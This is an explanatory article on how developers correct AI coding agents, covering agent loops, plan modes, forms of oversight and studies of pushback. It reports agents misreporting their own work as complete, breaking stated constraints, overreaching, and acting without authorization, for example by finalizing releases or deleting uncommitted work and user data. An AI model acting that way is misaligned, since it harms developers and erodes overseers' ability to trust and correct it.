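# How people correct the work of AI coding agents

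## What a coding agent does and where a person can correct it

A coding agent is a language model that works on a software project by calling tools in a loop. It searches and reads files, edits them, runs commands and tests, and uses the results to choose its next step. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the agent modes of Cursor and GitHub Copilot all work this way. A developer describes a result in ordinary language, and the agent may do all the work of producing it. People correct these agents often enough that researchers have begun to count the corrections. A person can edit a plan, refuse an action, stop a run, send back finished work or throw it away. These corrections differ mostly in how much the agent has done before the person steps in.

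Code completion, the older kind of AI help, left less to correct at once. A completion tool suggests the next line or few lines at the cursor, and the developer accepts or refuses each suggestion before it runs. Chat assistants offered longer answers, but the developer still had to apply the text by hand, as Anthropic's *Glossary* points out. *Sharp Tools* (Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues, 2025), a study of developers working with the agent in the code editor Cursor, describes how an agent acts on the project, gets feedback from it and revises its own output, so a developer can state a goal without giving low-level instructions. But the agent makes dozens of small choices on the way to that goal, and the developer doesn't recognize most of them as choices.

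### The agent loop

A coding agent consists of a model, which produces text, and a harness, the program around the model that runs its tool calls, applies permissions and shows its work to the user. Claude Code is a harness, and the Claude model runs inside it.

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, goes through the cycle for OpenAI's agent, and other agents differ little in outline:

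1. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working environment and the user's message.
2. The model replies with either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as running a command that lists the files in a folder.
3. If the reply is a tool call, the harness checks it against the permissions in force and runs it.
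4. The harness adds the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model.
5. The cycle repeats until the model replies without asking for a tool.

In an example from Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a user asks the model to fix the failing tests in one file. The model calls a tool to run the tests, and three fail. It then calls tools to read the file and its tests, edit the file, and run the tests again. All three pass, and the model ends with a one-line report.

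The model never touches the project directly. It requests a tool call, and nothing changes on disk until the harness runs the tool. UT Austin's *Coding agent fundamentals*, a 2026 lecture for programming students, stresses this because many people assume the opposite. An approval step can come between the request and the tool run. If the user or a rule refuses a call, the model receives a rejection message instead of a result, and it usually tries another approach or reports that it could not go on.

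A turn is one user message and everything the agent does in reply, which can run to hundreds of tool calls. (Anthropic's guide for programmers who build on its agent uses "turn" for a single round trip to a tool, but Bolin and Anthropic's glossary use it for the whole reply.) A session is one continuous exchange between a person and an agent, usually made of many turns. A handoff is any point where work or a decision passes between the agent and the person, and every turn ends in one.

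The model receives a correction as more text in its prompt. In Bolin's example, a user asks for an architecture diagram, then complains that it lacks the bike shed. Codex appends the complaint to everything already in the session and starts the loop again. The earlier attempt stays in the prompt, and the edited files stay on disk. So the person correcting an agent has to change what it does next and also deal with what it has already done. How much they have to deal with depends on when they make the correction.

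### One request with two readings

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes part of a real session about a web page of trending memes. The developer asked, "could we paginate?" The agent agreed and proposed changing the API, the interface through which the page gets its data, and making the page scrollable. It then built infinite scroll, in which new items load as the reader nears the bottom. The developer next wrote, "how do i navigate to the next page!?" and the agent replied that nobody needed to navigate by hand.

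The agent's reading was defensible, because infinite scroll also fetches a list in portions, and programmers call that pagination too. Tang and colleagues classify the episode as a misreading of the developer's intent caused by an underspecified request. It is a good test case because so little looks wrong. The code runs, and the agent's report uses the same word as the request.

Suppose, then, that a developer asks for pagination on a list, meaning numbered pages, and the agent sets about building infinite scroll.

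A developer can correct this misunderstanding most easily at the planning stage. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads and searches without editing the source files, then presents a plan for approval. If the plan mentions loading more items on scroll, the developer can reply "numbered pages, please", and the correction takes only that sentence and the time to read the plan. But if the plan only reads "add pagination to the list", the developer would approve it and the misunderstanding would remain. The UT Austin lecture advises students to name, before any edits, the evidence that will decide whether they accept the result. Here, that could be "I can click through to page 3", and writing it down would probably expose the misunderstanding immediately.

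Even between people, not every requirement comes up that early. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 100 tasks from paid software jobs on the freelance site Upwork and looked at when clients supplied details missing from their first request. On average, clients gave 69% of those details in the first quarter of the conversation and the rest later. The timestamps do not show when coding began.

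The next chance to correct the agent is an approval request, when the harness pauses and asks the user to allow or refuse one action. A harness set to ask about every edit would show the developer a change to the list, perhaps with some scroll-handling code in it. To refuse, the developer presses a key and writes a sentence of explanation, and any work the agent has already prepared on the wrong assumption is wasted. But the harness is asking whether the action may run, and an edit to the right file looks harmless. A developer on default settings may never see the request. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, interactive sessions in current versions start in a mode where a separate classifier model reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones instead of asking the user. The classifier is unlikely to block infinite scroll, because it poses no risk.

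While the agent works, the developer can watch its edits and step in. Interrupting stops the agent before it finishes its turn. In Claude Code, the Escape key cancels the running tool call, and the agent waits. Steering sends a new instruction that the agent reads between actions, without ending the run. Either way, the developer has had to spend attention, and the agent has already built something based on a misreading of the request. Some of that work may be reusable. For example, server code that delivers a list in portions can often serve numbered pages too, though numbered pages also need a total count.

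How much a late correction loses seems to depend on the job. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, took a piece of information out of the instructions for a task and supplied it later in a scripted user message, at 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the number of actions the job normally takes. They scored each condition by the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds. Where the missing piece was the goal, the results were:

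| When the agent learned the goal | Code-repair tasks | Short tool-use tasks |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| At 10% of the run | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| At 50% | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| At 90% | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| Never | 0.46 | 0.40 |

On the code tasks, a late correction helped less than an early one but was still far better than none. On the short tasks, which take 6 to 20 actions and mostly allow one correct approach, a correction near the end did not help. Across all kinds of missing information in the code tasks, the agents also took more unnecessary actions when the correction came later, averaging 0.7 before a correction at the 10% mark and 10.4 before one at the 90% mark. Gulati and colleagues treat those counts as an upper bound, since some of the exploration counted as unnecessary may have helped.

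The samples are small (21 pairings of task and model for the code-repair scores), and the models date from around the end of 2025. A script also always supplied the right information, so nobody had to do the hard part of noticing that something was missing. Pagination is probably closer to the code-repair tasks, since an agent can rewrite a component it has just written.

When the turn ends, the agent reports that pagination is in place. The developer opens the page, scrolls, and finds no page numbers. This is the point at which the meme developer asked about the next page. Checking the screen takes seconds and works well for a visible feature. The developer can now send pushback, a message that corrects, rejects or reports a failure in what the agent has just done, but then the agent has to run again and the developer has to check again. The alternative is takeover, in which the person finishes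 or repairs the work by hand.

A developer can also undo an agent's work by returning to a checkpoint, which is a saved state of the files and sometimes of the conversation. Claude Code creates one at each user message that starts a turn. If the agent built infinite scroll when the developer wanted numbered pages, restoring both files and conversation removes infinite scroll from the project and from the model's prompt. The developer can then ask again with the word "numbered" in the request. Claude Code's checkpoints do not track changes made by shell commands, and they cannot reverse changes to a remote system, such as a database or a live deployment.

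A diff, which shows the lines that a change adds and removes, takes longer to check than a screen and reveals different mistakes. Kumar and colleagues give an example in which a developer reads through the Cursor agent's changes, notices a function call that the agent altered by mistake, rejects that piece and goes on to the other five. A misread request is harder to correct this way because there is no single piece to reject. If the agent built infinite scroll when the developer wanted page numbers, every line may be correct, and the developer has to notice that the page numbers are missing from the diff. The agent's tests for scrolling will pass, and developers rely on passing tests.

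In a shared project, the change then usually goes into a pull request, a proposed set of changes that someone must accept before it joins the shared code. The reviewer may be a colleague who never saw the original request. If the agent built infinite scroll when the person wanted a different kind of pagination, that colleague could accept a pull request described as "Add pagination" because the description is accurate enough.

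Once the code is merged, the same correction takes a new change, review and release. By then other developers may have written code that depends on the scrolling list, and users may have come to expect it. Gulati and colleagues stopped measuring when the run ended, so their figures don't include the effort of making corrections after a merge.

A pagination mistake gets harder to correct gradually, because somebody can always rebuild a list. Other mistakes become hard to correct all at once. In another session that Tang and colleagues describe, an agent changed the configuration of a login system in a way that recreated its user pool, and the developer reported that the changes had destroyed existing user data. The last chance to correct the mistake easily was before the command ran, because even a careful review afterwards could only have established what data was gone.

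### Four forms of oversight

Developers pay more attention to some of these points than to others. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. All used agents for professional work at least weekly, and 13 had seven or more years of programming experience. The researchers asked what each person did before, during and after an agent's run, and sorted the answers into four forms of oversight.

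*A priori control* means setting limits and standing instructions before handing over any task. Developers list actions the agent must never take, or maintain a file of project rules for it to follow. A rule requiring numbered pages for lists in this application could have prevented the pagination mistake. Participants' use of these controls varied a lot. One called the instruction file "the most important asset" in the setup, while another used the default mode and had barely looked at the configuration.

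*Co-planning* means settling the goal and the approach with the agent. Participants drafted plans with it, questioned them, and broke large tasks into pieces small enough to test separately. When one participant couldn't get the plan right, they wrote the central piece of code by hand and gave it to the agent as an example to follow. Participants planned this way to reduce review and repair later.

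*Real-time monitoring* means watching the agent's actions or reasoning and stepping in. Participants rarely did this, and most never went looking for the agent's reasoning. Some relied on indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run.

Participants most often mentioned *post hoc review*, which means checking and correcting the output after the run. How strictly they reviewed depended on what the code was for. One developer read and approved every line of production code, while another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a demo. Participants also complained that each time the agent changes the code to fix something, they feel they must read all of it again.

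Twelve of the 17 interviewees worked at Microsoft, as do the researchers. Dhanorkar and colleagues had not planned this, but developers elsewhere hesitated to talk because of confidentiality agreements. The other five interviewees described similar experiences, though they are a small sample. The interview questions followed a before, during and after order, and unsurprisingly the answers did too. The researchers themselves call the scheme a useful organizing device.

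The finding about monitoring probably generalizes least. For production software, these developers mostly gave agents small tasks, which one participant said took a few dozen seconds to a minute. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that this is why hardly anyone watched the agents work. A developer who finds unwanted infinite scroll on the page after a minute has lost little time, but would lose much more if the task had taken an hour. Few of the 17 gave agents tasks that long.

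## How often agents still need correcting, and for what

Developers can describe in an interview how they oversee agents, but hardly anyone counts their own corrections, which session logs make possible. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions, with about 229,000 user prompts, from more than 700 public code repositories. The developers had all installed Entire, an open-source tool that records agent sessions and links them to the code the developer then commits (saves in the project's history).

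In the Claude Code sessions, which make up about 69% of the collection, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back in 45.7%. One or the other happened in about half of all turns. The agent stopped to ask a question in only about 3%.

### Pushback and discarded code

Of the code the agents produced, 59.4% survived into commits. An older figure of 44% is still cited, including by Tang and colleagues. It comes from the first version of *SWE-chat*, released in April 2026 with 6,000 sessions. The second version, from September 2026, supersedes it.

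To measure how much agent code survived, Baumann and colleagues replayed every edit an agent made, in order, and tagged each line as the agent's or as older code. They then checked which of the agent's lines remained when the developer committed the file. The 59.4% is a share of everything the agent wrote, including lines it later replaced itself. Developers kept 65.4% of the lines the agent did not replace. Most of the loss came from developers deleting agent code before the commit. In 92 of 100 such deletions that were audited, the deleted code did not reappear in the commit in any form. A deleted line isn't always a mistake, since a developer may request code to test an idea and then drop it.

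Some of the rise from 44% to 59% may reflect progress over the five months between versions, but the second version also describes different people using a different mix of tools. The number of repositories more than tripled, and Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 69%. Although waste fell between the versions, the combined rate of interruption and pushback rose from 44% of turns to 50%. Within the second version, the interruption and pushback rates both stayed roughly level from January to September.

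The pushback rate also depends on what counts as pushback. A small language model classified each user message, given the conversation before it, as a correction, a rejection, a failure report or none of these. Its instructions count a changed requirement as a correction, so "on second thought, skip the tests" is pushback even if the agent did exactly as asked. But "change the button color to blue" is listed as routine iteration, which isn't pushback. The 45.7% therefore includes some turns in which the agent made no mistake and leaves out some in which the developer saw the result and wanted it changed.

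The model correctly distinguished pushback from other messages 79% of the time on 100 messages that human annotators had labelled. If all its errors were in one direction, the true rate of pushback could be as low as 25% or as high as 67%. The errors probably partly cancel out, but the reported rate is not accurate to a decimal place.

The sample is biased because it consists of early adopters who chose to publish their sessions, and about 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own repository. The collection also includes logs only when the developer commits something, so sessions whose output was abandoned completely may be missing, which inflates the survival figure.

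Developers often push back on the agent's work, but they seem to get an acceptable result in most sessions, partly by correcting the agent. Another language model rated each session's success from 0 to 100, and 87.5% of sessions scored at least 50.

### What developers complain about

Baumann and colleagues counted corrections, while Tang and colleagues examined what had gone wrong before corrections, using 20,574 sessions. Of these, 14,789 came from SpecStory, a tool that exports chat histories, mostly from agents inside code editors. The other 5,785 came from the early months of SWE-chat, which Baumann and colleagues also used, so the two studies can't fully confirm each other.

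Tang and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to read each session in full and record every misalignment episode, a breakdown between developer and agent that shows in the developer's pushback. Each record had to quote the conversation. This produced 29,896 candidates, and a second pass by the same model rejected nearly half because the quotations didn't support them. Some of the rejected records faulted the agent for conduct that never bothered the developer. More often, they included claims that couldn't be confirmed from the log, for example that the agent had skipped a step when the step was only missing from the log. Two experts checked 200 of the remaining 16,118 episodes and judged 93% to be genuine.

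The model then labelled the episodes using a set of seven symptoms. About 30% of episodes have more than one symptom, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Symptom | Share of episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking a stated constraint | 38.33% | Asked for a minimal database change, the agent built a full migration workflow |
| Misreading the developer's intent | 26.95% | The agent built infinite scroll when the developer wanted page navigation |
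| Misreporting its own work | 22.58% | The agent declared ten of ten tasks complete, and the feature then failed on a missing database column |
| Faulty implementation | 17.82% | A new test expected the year 1961 where the existing function returned 1936 |
| Misdiagnosing the project | 11.56% | The agent insisted that the files causing a build failure did not exist |
| Doing more than the developer asked | 10.20% | Asked why a slide was in landscape, the agent changed the slide format |
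| Malformed commands | 2.87% | The agent used Bash syntax in a PowerShell window |

In the largest group of episodes, the agent broke a rule the developer had stated. The model attributed 74% of these to a plain failure to follow a clear instruction. Bad code ranks fourth. The ranking probably overstates somewhat how common broken rules are relative to bad code, because developers are more likely to send a message when the agent ignores an instruction. They may fix a small bug in the editor without messaging the agent, which leaves no episode in the log.

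Tang and colleagues found that in 90.50% of episodes, the developer lost only effort and trust. Another 8.44% damaged the system in a way that was easy to reverse, and 11 episodes, or 0.07%, did damage that was hard to reverse. In most of those 11, an agent acted without authorization, for example by finalizing a release without confirmation, or by rewriting the project's history and deleting uncommitted work. The model agreed with the experts less often on severity than on any other label, at 64%. When the researchers reran the analysis on 500 sessions with a different model, the hard-to-reverse share stayed below 2%, which is a much looser bound than 0.07%.

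The study's log shows a resolution in only 1,504 of the 16,118 episodes (9.33%). In 91.49% of those resolutions (about 1,376, or 8.5% of all episodes), the agent fixed the problem after explicit correction from the developer. The developer took over in 5.52%, and the agent corrected itself in 2.99%. How the other nine-tenths of episodes ended is unknown, so these percentages don't establish how often agents fix their own mistakes overall. Developers report failures more readily than they confirm successes, and they usually make repairs by hand outside the chat.

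The high percentage is also partly a result of the method. The data include an episode only if a developer pushed back, so they leave out bugs that an agent noticed and fixed before anyone complained. The 2.99% therefore can't be an estimate of how often agents catch their own errors. At most, it shows that when a developer complained and the log records a fix, the fix usually came after the complaint.

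### Whether corrections are becoming rarer

Tang and colleagues found 0.132 misalignment episodes per turn in editor sessions and 0.051, or about one in twenty turns, in sessions with command-line agents such as Claude Code. Baumann and colleagues found pushback in nearly half of turns, in data that partly overlaps. Most of the gap probably comes from different definitions, so both rates can be fair descriptions of much the same work. Tang and colleagues count several annoyed messages about one problem as one episode, and each episode had to pass the evidence check. A message that only changes the requirements doesn't necessarily count as an episode.

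Misalignment per turn, as Tang and colleagues measure it, fell between February 2025 and April 2026. Their fitted line drops by about 0.12 episodes per turn over those fifteen months, nearly as much as the average rate for editor sessions. Some of the fall may reflect developers changing tools, because command-line sessions have a lower rate and are concentrated in the later months. The researchers repeated the trend analysis for individual symptoms within each setting, but they report the fall in the overall rate only for the two settings combined.

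The mix of complaints also changed. Faulty implementation, misdiagnosis and overreach shrank as shares of all episodes, while broken constraints and false reports of success grew. The share of broken constraints grew in both editor and command-line sessions. The evidence for growth in false reports is weaker, because the increase isn't statistically significant in either setting alone and command-line sessions have more false reports to begin with. Even if their share did grow, there may not be more false reports than before, because the total number of episodes shrank.

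Tang and colleagues suggest that training may have caused this shift. Model makers can reward code for passing tests, but they have a harder time scoring whether an agent followed a developer's rule or described its work honestly. That would explain why agents improved faster at writing code than at following rules and reporting honestly, though this can't be tested with the logs.

Measurements of skill show much faster change. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest time horizons from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. *Robustness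 check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data to account for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

An agent can do 27 hours of skilled work and still draw pushback every other turn, partly because METR's horizon tasks have checkable answers and a person's request often doesn't. METR also tried tasks that depend on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. The horizon is also, by definition, the task length at which the model fails half the time.

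Another reason is that a turn is a poor measure of work. The median Claude Code turn in SWE-chat lasted about 20 seconds, and nine in ten ended within a minute and a half. If agents did a week's work per turn and people still pushed back on half the turns, the pushback rate would stay the same, even though people were correcting far less for the amount of work done. Median turn length stayed about the same through September 2026, though an agent may now get more done in 20 seconds than it did in January.

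Companies that build these models still steer them closely. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, AI wrote most of the production code at Google DeepMind, yet about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. That category is broad and seems to include both a developer who redirected the agent once and one who wrote half the change. Still, only about one change in eight needed neither. In late November the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, as a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements are compatible, because an agent can speed up a lab a good deal while people still steer most of its work.

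### Which corrections a better agent removes

Some researchers expect coding agents to still need people, however skilled the agents become. Wang, Yang and colleagues, in *Position*, argue that research has focused on agents finishing tasks alone, when the harder problem is now whether people can understand, trust and direct them. They think collaboration will remain worth studying even if AI takes over coding, because agents doing more complex work face more decisions, and many of those decisions are personal, specific to one organization, or dependent on information only one person has. In their account, people's effort moves from writing code to specifying and evaluating it.

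That reply is right about some corrections and wrong about others, because people correct agents for different reasons. In the pagination request, if the agent builds numbered pages with broken links, it lacked skill. If it builds infinite scroll, the developer had a preference but didn't state it. If it builds numbered pages as asked, and the developer sees all forty of them and decides the list needs a search box, the developer formed that wish on seeing the result. And if the agent puts a good page on the live site without asking, the correction is about authority.

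Any match with Tang and colleagues' categories is rough, because no study sorts corrections this way and their model couldn't determine a cause for 27% of episodes.

As agents become more capable, they should stop needing corrections for lack of skill. Faulty code and misdiagnosis already make up shrinking shares of complaints. Agents do best when the environment exposes an error immediately. Among malformed commands with a visible resolution, agents corrected about 20% themselves, compared with 3% overall. Training could in principle also stop agents from breaking constraints, since an agent told to leave a file alone has all the information it needs to comply. But an agent's time horizon doesn't measure whether it follows constraints, and broken constraints have grown as a share of complaints while other skills improved. Better agents could end these corrections only if developers train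 models to obey stated rules as hard as they train them to write working code.

In 44% of misread-intent episodes, the developer's request left out something consequential. A more capable agent could fill some of these gaps by looking at how the application's other lists work, remembering what this developer chose last month, or asking. But it can't infer something it has no evidence for, such as a promise the developer made to a client over the phone. More capable agents would therefore need fewer of these corrections, perhaps far fewer, but how many remain would depend on how much of the developer's situation the agent can see.

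Wishes that form on seeing the result are harder to remove. Wang and colleagues define task alignment as

G = sim(z_H, z_C)

where z_H is the task the user intends, z_C is the task as the agent has understood it, and sim measures how alike the two are. A perfect interpreter would make them identical. But the formula needs a z_H that exists when the agent reads the request. A developer who hasn't yet seen forty page numbers has no view on them, so there is nothing for the agent to match.

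Baumann and colleagues grouped user prompts by topic, and two topics tied for the highest pushback rate, at 74%. One was frontend interface work, where people judge by looking. The other was debugging version-control metadata, mostly in Entire's own repository, so seeing the result can't fully explain the high rates. Outright changes of goal seem fairly uncommon. A language model classed users as "mind changers", who change the goal partway through, in 4.6% of vibe-coding sessions and 8.0% of the rest. The most common type was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps a stable goal and corrects how the agent carries it out. Some of these corrections must come from seeing the result, but the label doesn't separate them from corrections based on requirements the developer had all along.

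More capable agents may even receive more corrections of this kind. When an agent can produce a new version in a minute, a developer has time to look at five versions and object to each, and each correction takes very little effort.

Corrections about authority depend least on the agent's skill. The agent that finalized a release without confirmation may have prepared it flawlessly. A better agent would avoid many such violations by recognizing that the decision belonged to somebody else, but that person would still have to make it. People can give permission in advance, and they may give more of it as agents prove reliable, but more is at stake when the agent can do more. Anthropic warns in *When AI builds itself* that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of humans losing control, and that ways of securing, monitoring and shaping AI systems would then matter much more.

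### The case for full autonomy

Someone who expects full autonomy can accept these distinctions and still think people will have little left to correct. Vibe coding, in which the agent writes nearly all the committed code, grew in SWE-chat from under 20% of sessions in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months. Agents' task horizons double every 3.6 months, so no particular lack of skill would matter for long. An agent with access to a company's messages, old decisions and customer complaints would know most of what its developer forgot to mention. Managers hand decisions to employees whose work they no longer check, and could do the same with agents.

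Evidence from AI research strengthens this case. METR examined how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and Newsroom America gives METR's estimate as possibly a factor of two. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) takes the assessment as a strong reason to expect full automation of AI research sooner, since AI is already much better at that research than Davidson had realized and is improving faster. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also writes that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

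A twofold speed-up is also compatible with constant supervision. An expert told Der Spiegel (2026) in the summer that humans still decide which part of the code the AI should improve. The magazine added that Anthropic's developers, who use AI to write more than 80% of the code for their AI systems, must check it line by line. AI research also suits autonomous agents better than building a web page for a client does, because scores can measure much of the progress in research but not the client's opinion of the page.

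Wang and colleagues also consider the objection that research should put capabilities first and that product builders can add the human side later. They reply that better collaborators won't emerge without deliberate work, and point to the step from GPT-3 to ChatGPT, which required training on human preferences. The growing share of broken constraints fits their reply. But the ChatGPT example also supports the other side, because a lab used training to remove much of what made a model awkward to work with.

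The other objection is that studying agents with real people costs too much to scale. Wang and colleagues propose training simulated users on records of real developers, so that agents could practice with them. If a simulator predicted a developer's reactions accurately, an agent could consult it instead and take less of the developer's time, even for preferences that form only on seeing the result. Wang and colleagues concede that current simulators are too uniform and too cooperative for this. To replace the developer's reaction to forty page numbers, a simulator would have to predict a preference the developer had not yet formed.

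Even that would leave authority with people until they chose to give it up, and they will probably do so at very different speeds. A developer risks little by letting an agent decide everything about a demo or an internal script, while a company risks much more by letting one decide when to change its login system.

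## Agreeing on the plan before the agent starts

A developer who isn't ready to let an agent decide everything can ask for a plan first, and most makers of coding agents now offer a plan mode. A misunderstanding is easy to correct at that stage, but the developer has to notice it while reading the plan, or the agent has to uncover it by asking a question.

### How plan modes work

In Claude Code, the developer presses Shift+Tab until plan mode comes on, or begins a message with "/plan". Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes the steps that follow:

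1. The agent reads files and runs commands to explore the project, while the harness blocks edits to the source. (The block doesn't apply in sessions started with the option to skip all permission checks.)
2. The agent writes a plan and presents it.
3. The developer approves the plan, replies with changes, or opens it in a text editor and rewrites it directly.
4. Approval ends plan mode, and the agent starts editing. The developer chooses at this point whether to review each edit or let the agent continue in auto mode, where a classifier model checks its actions.

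Cursor's *Plan Mode* follows a similar sequence, except that the agent asks clarifying questions before it researches the code. The plan is a text file that the developer can edit, or save in the project for colleagues to read. Cursor suggests the mode automatically when a request contains words typical of complex tasks, and advises skipping it for quick changes.

Other tools differ mostly in how the developer responds. In xAI's *Plan Mode* (2026), the developer can comment on a line of the plan, then approve the plan with its comments or send it back. GitHub (2026) announced in January that Copilot's command-line agent can ask the developer follow-up questions while it plans. Google's Gemini CLI gained a similar question tool in March. In *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI*, Kipruto, Wotherspoon and Lyalin (2026) present it as an alternative to guessing what the user wants.

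"Read-only" isn't always a guarantee. xAI's harness rejects the agent's editing tools during planning, but a shell command can still write to a file.

If the agent builds the wrong thing from an approved plan, Cursor recommends reverting the changes, making the plan more specific and running it again, rather than fixing the result through follow-up messages. Cursor says this is often faster but gives no measurements.

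Developers can also agree on a plan with an agent without using a plan mode. The programmer Ronacher (2025) hardly used Claude Code's plan mode because an early version kept asking for permissions. Ronacher instead has the agent ask clarifying questions and works with it on a shared text file, which then serves as the handoff.

### What a pagination plan should expose

Suppose again that a developer asks for pagination and means numbered pages. A plan that only promises to "add pagination" would hide a misreading, but a better one might contain these lines:

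- Show 20 items at a time, with numbered links below the list. There are 800 items, so this makes 40 pages.
- Change the API to accept a page number and return the total number of items.
- Go back to page 1 when the reader changes a filter.
- Assumption: no other list in the application has pagination to match.
- Done when clicking "3" shows items 41 to 60.

If the agent had read the request as infinite scroll, it would have written in the first line that more items load near the bottom, and the developer would probably have caught it. The line about filters settles something the developer may not have considered. The developer might see the number 40 and want a search box before the agent has built any pages, although some people will only want one after seeing the links.

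OpenAI's *plan prompt (#9975)*, a revision of the instructions that Codex receives in plan mode, requires a plan to be "decision complete", so that whoever implements it has no choices left to make. The plan must list its assumptions and give observable acceptance criteria. The agent should look up facts it can find in the project, such as how existing lists work, and ask the developer early about preferences. Each question should offer two to four options and a recommended default. If the developer doesn't answer, the agent should use the default and record it as an assumption.

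The same prompt requires exact file paths, function names and type signatures. These details help the model that writes the code, but they make the document so long that a developer could easily miss one line about scrolling. The assumptions and acceptance criteria matter most to a person looking for misunderstandings. Developers can also supply the criteria themselves. OpenAI's *Best practices* recommends putting a "done when" condition in the first request, and asking Codex to interview the developer if the idea is still vague.

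Developers also told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they don't always know in advance how much detail an agent needs. One gave the example of a plan for a trip from X to Y with a break at T. The agent wrote code for exactly that route, but the developer wanted the length of the stop to be a parameter.

The interviewees also relied on the plan when they reviewed the finished work. They assumed the agent had followed it, and judged the output partly by how good the plan looked. This fails if the agent departs from the plan, and a good plan may then even lead developers to check bad code less closely. A criterion like clicking "3" is safer because the developer can try it on the page.

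### Research systems for planning together

Research prototypes let people shape the plan more freely, including after work has begun. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft system in which a lead agent directs others that browse the web, write code and handle files. If a request seems unclear, the lead agent asks about it. It then writes a plan as a short list of plain-language steps, which the user can edit directly or change by sending a message. The agents start work when the user accepts the plan. If the plan stops working partway through, the lead agent drafts a new one, which the user must also approve.

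Mozannar and colleagues tested how much a user's help could improve the system's results, with a language model playing the user. The test used 162 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that often require web searches and work with files. The system completed 30.3% of tasks alone, 42.6% with a simulated user that ran on a stronger model, and 51.9% with one that ran on the system's own model but had a human-written solution plan for each task. It asked the user with the plans for help in only 10% of tasks.

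These gains don't measure the effect of planning alone. The simulated user commented on the plan, answered requests for help during the run, and supplied the final answer whenever the system produced none. The better-informed user supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks, which could account for up to 18 of the 21.6 points gained. Mozannar and colleagues regard the results as a lower bound, because a real user can step in at any time. But real users don't usually have a written solution in front of them, so the gain could also be smaller in practice. The plans were also short, with a median of two steps, which left little to correct.

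*Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that puts the agent's plan inside a document editor for scientific researchers. Users can edit each step, assign it to the agent or do it themselves, run steps one at a time, and correct the result of one step before the next begins. In a lab study, 16 researchers worked on open questions from their own projects, once with Cocoa and once with a chat interface to an agent.

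Participants edited 28 of the 86 plan steps they completed and reassigned 15 of them. They rated Cocoa easier to steer than chat (a median of 4 out of 5 versus 3), and nobody rated it harder to steer. Ratings for ease of use and general usefulness did not differ significantly, but a study of 16 people could miss a moderate difference.

Compared with chat, Cocoa mostly changed what participants did after the first plan. They spent about as much of the session planning in Cocoa as in chat (21.5% and 17.4%, not a significant difference). But they spent 15.2% of the session working on the agent's intermediate results, compared with 3.1% in chat, and less time passively reading output. They often revised the plan after seeing what a step produced. The chat version had no editable plan, so the study can't separate the benefit of approving a plan at the start from the benefit of changing it along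 the way. The time figures suggest that changing it along the way mattered more.

Seven of the participants then used Cocoa for a week on real projects. In the lab, most had handed every step to the agent, partly out of curiosity, but during the week they kept more steps for themselves, especially strategic decisions and the core research idea. A coding plan could likewise include a step where the developer looks at a draft page and picks the layout, since some preferences form only when people see the result.

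Neither evaluation used the kind of software projects coding agents work on, and later work with Magentic-UI has moved toward studying how people verify the agent's work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports a study in which twelve employees of a large technology firm ran three tasks at once, some of which led the agent into errors.

### When a question is worth asking

An agent that asked about everything it was unsure of would rarely misunderstand its user, but it would be too tedious to use. Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, analyzed this trade-off in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, a 1999 paper about software that shares control with its user. His example was a program that read a user's email and could schedule meetings. It estimated how likely the user was to want a meeting scheduled, then compared the expected value of doing nothing,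 asking and acting. It did nothing when the probability was low, asked when it was in between, and acted when it was high.

A coding agent that has received a request must do something, so its choice is between asking and proceeding. Let *p* be the chance that its best guess is wrong, *R* the cost of redoing the work if it is, and *Q* the cost of the question. Proceeding costs *pR* on average. Asking costs *Q*, provided the answer settles the matter. The agent should therefore ask when

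*pR* > *Q*

In an invented example, an agent has a 20% chance of choosing the wrong kind of pagination, redoing the work would take 30 minutes, and answering a question would take the developer 4 minutes. Proceeding without asking leads to 0.2 × 30 = 6 minutes of rework on average, so the agent should ask, which saves an average of 2 minutes. The developer would still confirm the agent's guess four times out of five, which may be why worthwhile questions can feel like a nuisance. Asking breaks even when the chance of error is 4/30, or about 13%. At 10%, the expected rework is only 3 minutes, so the agent should proceed without asking.

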